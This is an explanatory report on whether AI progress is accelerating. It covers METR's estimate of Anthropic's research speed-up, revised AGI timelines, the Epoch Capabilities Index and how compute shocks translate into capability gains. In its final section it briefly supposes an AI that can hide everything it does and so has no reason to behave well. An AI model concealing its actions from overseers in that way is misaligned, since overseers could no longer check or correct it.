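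Data on how companies use AI also point to a steep but gradual rise, which would look like a sudden jump to anyone who checked only once a year. The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks there rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. Until June, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than the research staff, but by mid-August they worked about three times as many.

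### Whether other developers are speeding up too

When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

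Anthropic may also be unusual. Its models are particularly good at coding, its staff can use them before anyone else, and its spending on computing has grown faster than OpenAI's. A developer with weaker models or fewer spare chips would gain less from AI research labour. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power, so AI may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up less than these measures do.

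There is little sign that Anthropic exaggerated how fast it was moving when METR studied it, since its public statements in August were more cautious than its private ones. It might have had a motive to exaggerate, because it invited METR's researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

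In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the research ability of public models is also improving fast, but that this improvement is getting harder for outsiders to measure.

### Forecasts that rely on this evidence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, an increase about 80 percent as large as METR's. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

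They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

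| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

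The agreement between these methods provides less support than it appears to, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data and share any errors in those sources. The earliest date also comes from the few simulated runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure. Dropping runs that fit the evidence badly is reasonable, but when almost all runs fit badly, the model itself may be wrong, and its most extreme runs are then a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues are still investigating why their model missed the acceleration.

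The forecasts also depend heavily on the size of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised if progress at Anthropic were only 1.3 times as fast as before, in which case AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a figure of 1.24 would have given little reason to revise a forecast like his.

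## Whether an input shock would make capability jump

A tenfold jump in computing power would probably put the best AI models less than a year ahead of their trend. Capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds about as many points as the last one, even though it costs far more.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks often become useless within a year or two, because the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in its capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the share of a benchmark a model gets right follows an S-shaped curve:

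score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores climb when capability is close to that difficulty. When C equals D, the model gets half the answers right. A computer finds the values that best fit the known scores, of which the paper had 1,324, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index rescales C so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

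The record score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out, even though the fit uses no release dates or compute figures.

A single number simplifies a model's abilities. Claude models, for example, do better at coding than the formula predicts and worse on a test that uses images. The benchmarks also contain mistakes. Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, one of its own mathematics tests, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Correcting them raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same.

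### From compute to index points

Effective compute grows by a fairly constant factor each year, while the index rises by a fairly constant number of points. If the growth in compute drives the rise in the index, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The scaling laws are consistent with this, since each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion.

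Benchmark percentages can make the returns look worse than this. In an example from CSET, the Georgetown University research center, raising the computing budget for an earlier generation of coding models from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that worked from about 65 to 75 percent. A $1 billion model would reach only about 80 percent, and a $1 trillion model 90 percent. But going from 80 to 90 percent means halving the failures. On the scale behind the S-shaped curve, the first tenfold increase adds 0.48 and each later one adds a little under 0.3, so the returns hardly diminish after the first step.

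The number of points a shock adds is then

points = 14 × ln(k) / ln(g)

where k is the size of the shock and g is the yearly growth of effective compute. The part after the 14 is the number of years ahead of trend. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, g is 13.5. A tenfold shock is then worth 0.9 years or 12 points, and a hundredfold shock 1.8 years or 25 points.

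The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number here. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper on the index, gives sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold. The table also uses the latest rate for training compute, fivefold a year.

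| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Tenfold compute shock | Hundredfold compute shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 3× | 0.9 years, 12 points | 1.8 years, 25 points |
| 5× | 3× | 0.9 years, 12 points | 1.7 years, 24 points |
| 5× | 6× | 0.7 years, 9 points | 1.4 years, 19 points |
| 5× | 10× | 0.6 years, 8 points | 1.2 years, 16 points |
| 5× | none without larger runs | 1.4 years, 20 points | 2.9 years, 40 points |

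The faster algorithms improve, the less a compute shock is worth, because compute then accounts for less of an ordinary year's progress. The last row covers the opposite possibility, that algorithms have become more efficient only because training runs have grown. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest this. In one of them, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If most algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way, a much larger run would also make algorithms more efficient. But those runs were very small, and Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better training data, which doesn't need a larger run.

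A more serious problem is that 14 points a year may be too high a rate for a shock to compute alone. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, even though training compute was growing about as fast as it is now. At that rate, a developer who used ten times as much compute on pretraining and changed nothing else would gain about 5 points instead of 12.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and found a close relationship. By their formula, even a 12-point gain makes the tasks AI can complete six or seven times as long, and a 25-point gain makes them nearly fifty times as long. After a tenfold shock, a model that could do a day's work could do more than a week's. Ordinary progress would produce the same change about eleven months later.

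### How delays shrink a shock

Suppose a developer sets out to train a model with 40 times as much compute as the largest run so far, about the most that existing chips allow. If the model were ready tomorrow, it would be 20 points ahead of the trend. In practice, that lead could shrink quickly. Trial runs and the final run might take a year, and the largest run would have grown 4.5-fold by then anyway. The developer might also have to settle on its algorithms six months earlier than usual, and a shortage of good data might make the run only half as effective as its size suggests. These last two numbers are guesses.

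| Situation | Points ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| The model is ready at once | 20 |
| It takes a year | 12 |
| Its algorithms are also six months out of date | 9 |
| Poor data also halves the value of the compute | 5 |

That leaves a lead of about four months from a fortyfold increase in the largest training run.

Engineering could cause further delay. Epoch AI expects no data center to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to Backlist. Until then, a developer that wanted to train a model on more chips than one site could hold would have to spread the training across several sites.

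A model can be overtaken while its development is delayed, as GPT-4.5 was. OpenAI released it in February 2025, after a longer and harder development than the company seems to have expected. It scored 137.6 on the index, 2 points above the trend for non-reasoning models and about four months ahead of it, so enlarging the model had worked. But o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5, and even o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January, scored 4 points higher. OpenAI's researchers had found a better way to use the chips while the company was still enlarging the old kind of model.

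### What sudden spending bought xAI and Meta

No developer has yet made the world's largest training run jump far above its trend, so the calculation has not been tested directly. The closest case is a company that spends heavily to catch up. The table compares several models with the trend for the best reasoning models, using Epoch AI's scores and release dates. The fitted trend ends in June 2026, so the last comparison for each company relies on extrapolation.

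| Model | Release | Score | Trend | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 (xAI) | December 2024 | 130.8 | 140.8 | 9 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 145.4 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 149.0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 157.6 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 164.4 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 133.0 | 145.3 | 10 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 159.6 | 6 |
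| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 164.2 | 8 |

xAI's rise was remarkably fast. Within seven months of Grok-2, having built Colossus, it had made up 8 points against a moving trend and was within a point of the record. By the formula, this is what one would expect from increasing effective compute 4.5-fold more than rivals did.

But compute explains only part of Grok 4's gain. Training Grok 3 took about 4×10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶. That difference and three months of ordinary algorithmic progress should have added less than 3 points, but Grok 4 gained almost 8. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the rest. Since then xAI has fallen back to about seven months behind, although it built the largest data center in the world.

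Meta's capital spending grew rapidly in 2024 and again in 2025. Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, its models gained about four months on the trend, but they had lost some of that gain by August. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic, yet the best model Anthropic released in April 2026 scored more than 3 points higher than Muse Spark.

In both cases, a surge of money took the company a large part of the way to the frontier but did not put it ahead. If anything, these cases overstate the effect of money, because a company that is catching up can copy methods its rivals have already tested, and one trying to get far ahead can't. On the other hand, the trend line follows only record-breaking models, so it is a hard standard for any single developer to meet.

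### Whether the index has bent

The 2023 surge in chip sales had no immediate effect on the record score. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Over the next year, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points. This fits the idea that new chips take about a year to lead to better models, but the evidence is weak because GPT-4's score is uncertain. Its 90 percent interval is 121 to 130, and a chart by Globaia, which uses newer data from Epoch AI, puts it at 122. If GPT-4's score were 122, the rise would look much more even.

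Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on the index became 90 percent faster in April 2024. Later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures, a separate straight line for reasoning models fit best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

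Epoch AI's trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were 4.7 points apart in September 2024, about nine months of progress at the old pace. Training compute did not jump then, so a new training method explains the gap better than a surge in inputs does. The large increase in chips since 2022 may still have helped indirectly, because reasoning models produce long chains of text before they answer, and developers could not otherwise have offered them to millions of users.

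The clearest sign of a second bend came in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and beat the previous record by 5 points. The trend for that date was 167.9, so the model was 6 points, or about five months, ahead. Its score was at the top of the 90 percent range that Epoch AI's trend gives for the next record. Either a threefold jump in effective compute or a period of faster research would be enough to produce such a gain, and METR estimates that Anthropic's research has sped up.

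Epoch AI says that AI may have contributed to the research but cautions that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. A single model's score can shift. *AI software progress* gave the previous record-holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a score of 166 in mid-September, almost exactly on the trend, but by November its score was 169, a change half as large as Fable 5.2's lead. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method in the meantime, although this moved most scores by only about a point. An error in one model's score is a less likely explanation now that two models from different developers, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, top the index.

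### Several shocks at once

Shocks to different inputs each multiply effective compute, so the points they add to the index can be summed. Suppose a government pools the chips of the five leading American developers and gives one training run all of their research chips for four months. Suppose also that a surge in spending has added 6 percent to the stock of chips, as in the earlier example with slow suppliers, and that AI research labour has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress for a year, so efficiency has risen ninefold instead of threefold.

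| Shock | Increase in effective compute | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers pool their chips | 3.5× | 7 |
| One run takes all the research chips | 7.3× | 11 |
| Spending surges, after a year | 1.06× | 0.3 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress for a year | 3× | 6 |
| All four | 81× | 24 |

Together they would put the project 1.7 years ahead of trend before any delays. This is an extreme case, and its parts conflict. AI systems need chips to do research, so a developer that gives every research chip to one training run can't use those chips for AI research labour during the run.

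Consolidation could also bring a gain that the table leaves out, because the developers would share their methods as well as their chips. The record has passed from one developer to another twelve times since GPT-4, by Globaia's count, so no one company seems to have had all the best ideas for long. A combined project might therefore improve on every member's algorithms right away, if rival teams could be persuaded to cooperate.

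### One-off shocks and lasting changes

A tenfold shock puts the index 12 points ahead of its trend, and if growth then returns to normal, the lead stays at 12 points. A lasting change in the growth rate can have a much smaller effect at first but a larger one eventually. If training compute grew ninefold a year instead of 4.5-fold, the index would rise by about 18 points a year. The index would take a little over three years to build the same 12-point lead, but the lead would keep growing.

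Doubling the pace of all progress would produce that lead in under eleven months. After three years, the index would be 42 points ahead of the old trend, a bigger lead than a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would produce.

More chips alone are unlikely to cause a lasting acceleration, because once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can't grow faster than total chip production for long. If the largest run then grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of chips does today, the index would rise by 11 points a year instead of 14.

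AI research labour could do more, because it can speed up algorithmic progress without extra factories. It could raise the growth rate for as long as AI kept getting better at research.

The same reasoning applies to a collapse. If the largest training run stopped growing but algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, the index would continue to rise by about 6 points a year. After two years it would be 12 points higher than at the start, but 16 points below the old trend. In a real bust, developers would probably also have less money for experiments and researchers, which would slow algorithmic progress and increase the shortfall.

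### Smooth scores and abrupt effects

Capability can rise smoothly on an index while its effects on the world come suddenly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how likely this is. Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The first version foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. Chimpanzees similarly have nearly all the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact.

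*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI crossing a critical threshold to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons dwindle to nothing within a thousand generations. Adding a little more uranium can raise the average to 1.01, and the thousand neutrons then become more than 20 million over the same number of generations.

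Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky objected that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can add many abilities at once. Christiano's argument is strong for abilities that companies measure and sell, but weaker for others, such as an AI's ability to hide what it is doing. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, while one that can hide everything may not.

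Useful work may also have thresholds. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. A 12-point shock might change a great deal if the resulting model met that standard, but little otherwise.

An input shock would bring any such threshold forward by months rather than decades. But it would also reduce the warning, because the developer would skip intermediate models that people could otherwise study for most of a year. The most important threshold may be the point where AI research labour can keep speeding itself up. Past that point, algorithms would no longer improve at a fixed threefold rate, and a shock that looked like a one-off gain of 12 points could begin a lasting acceleration.
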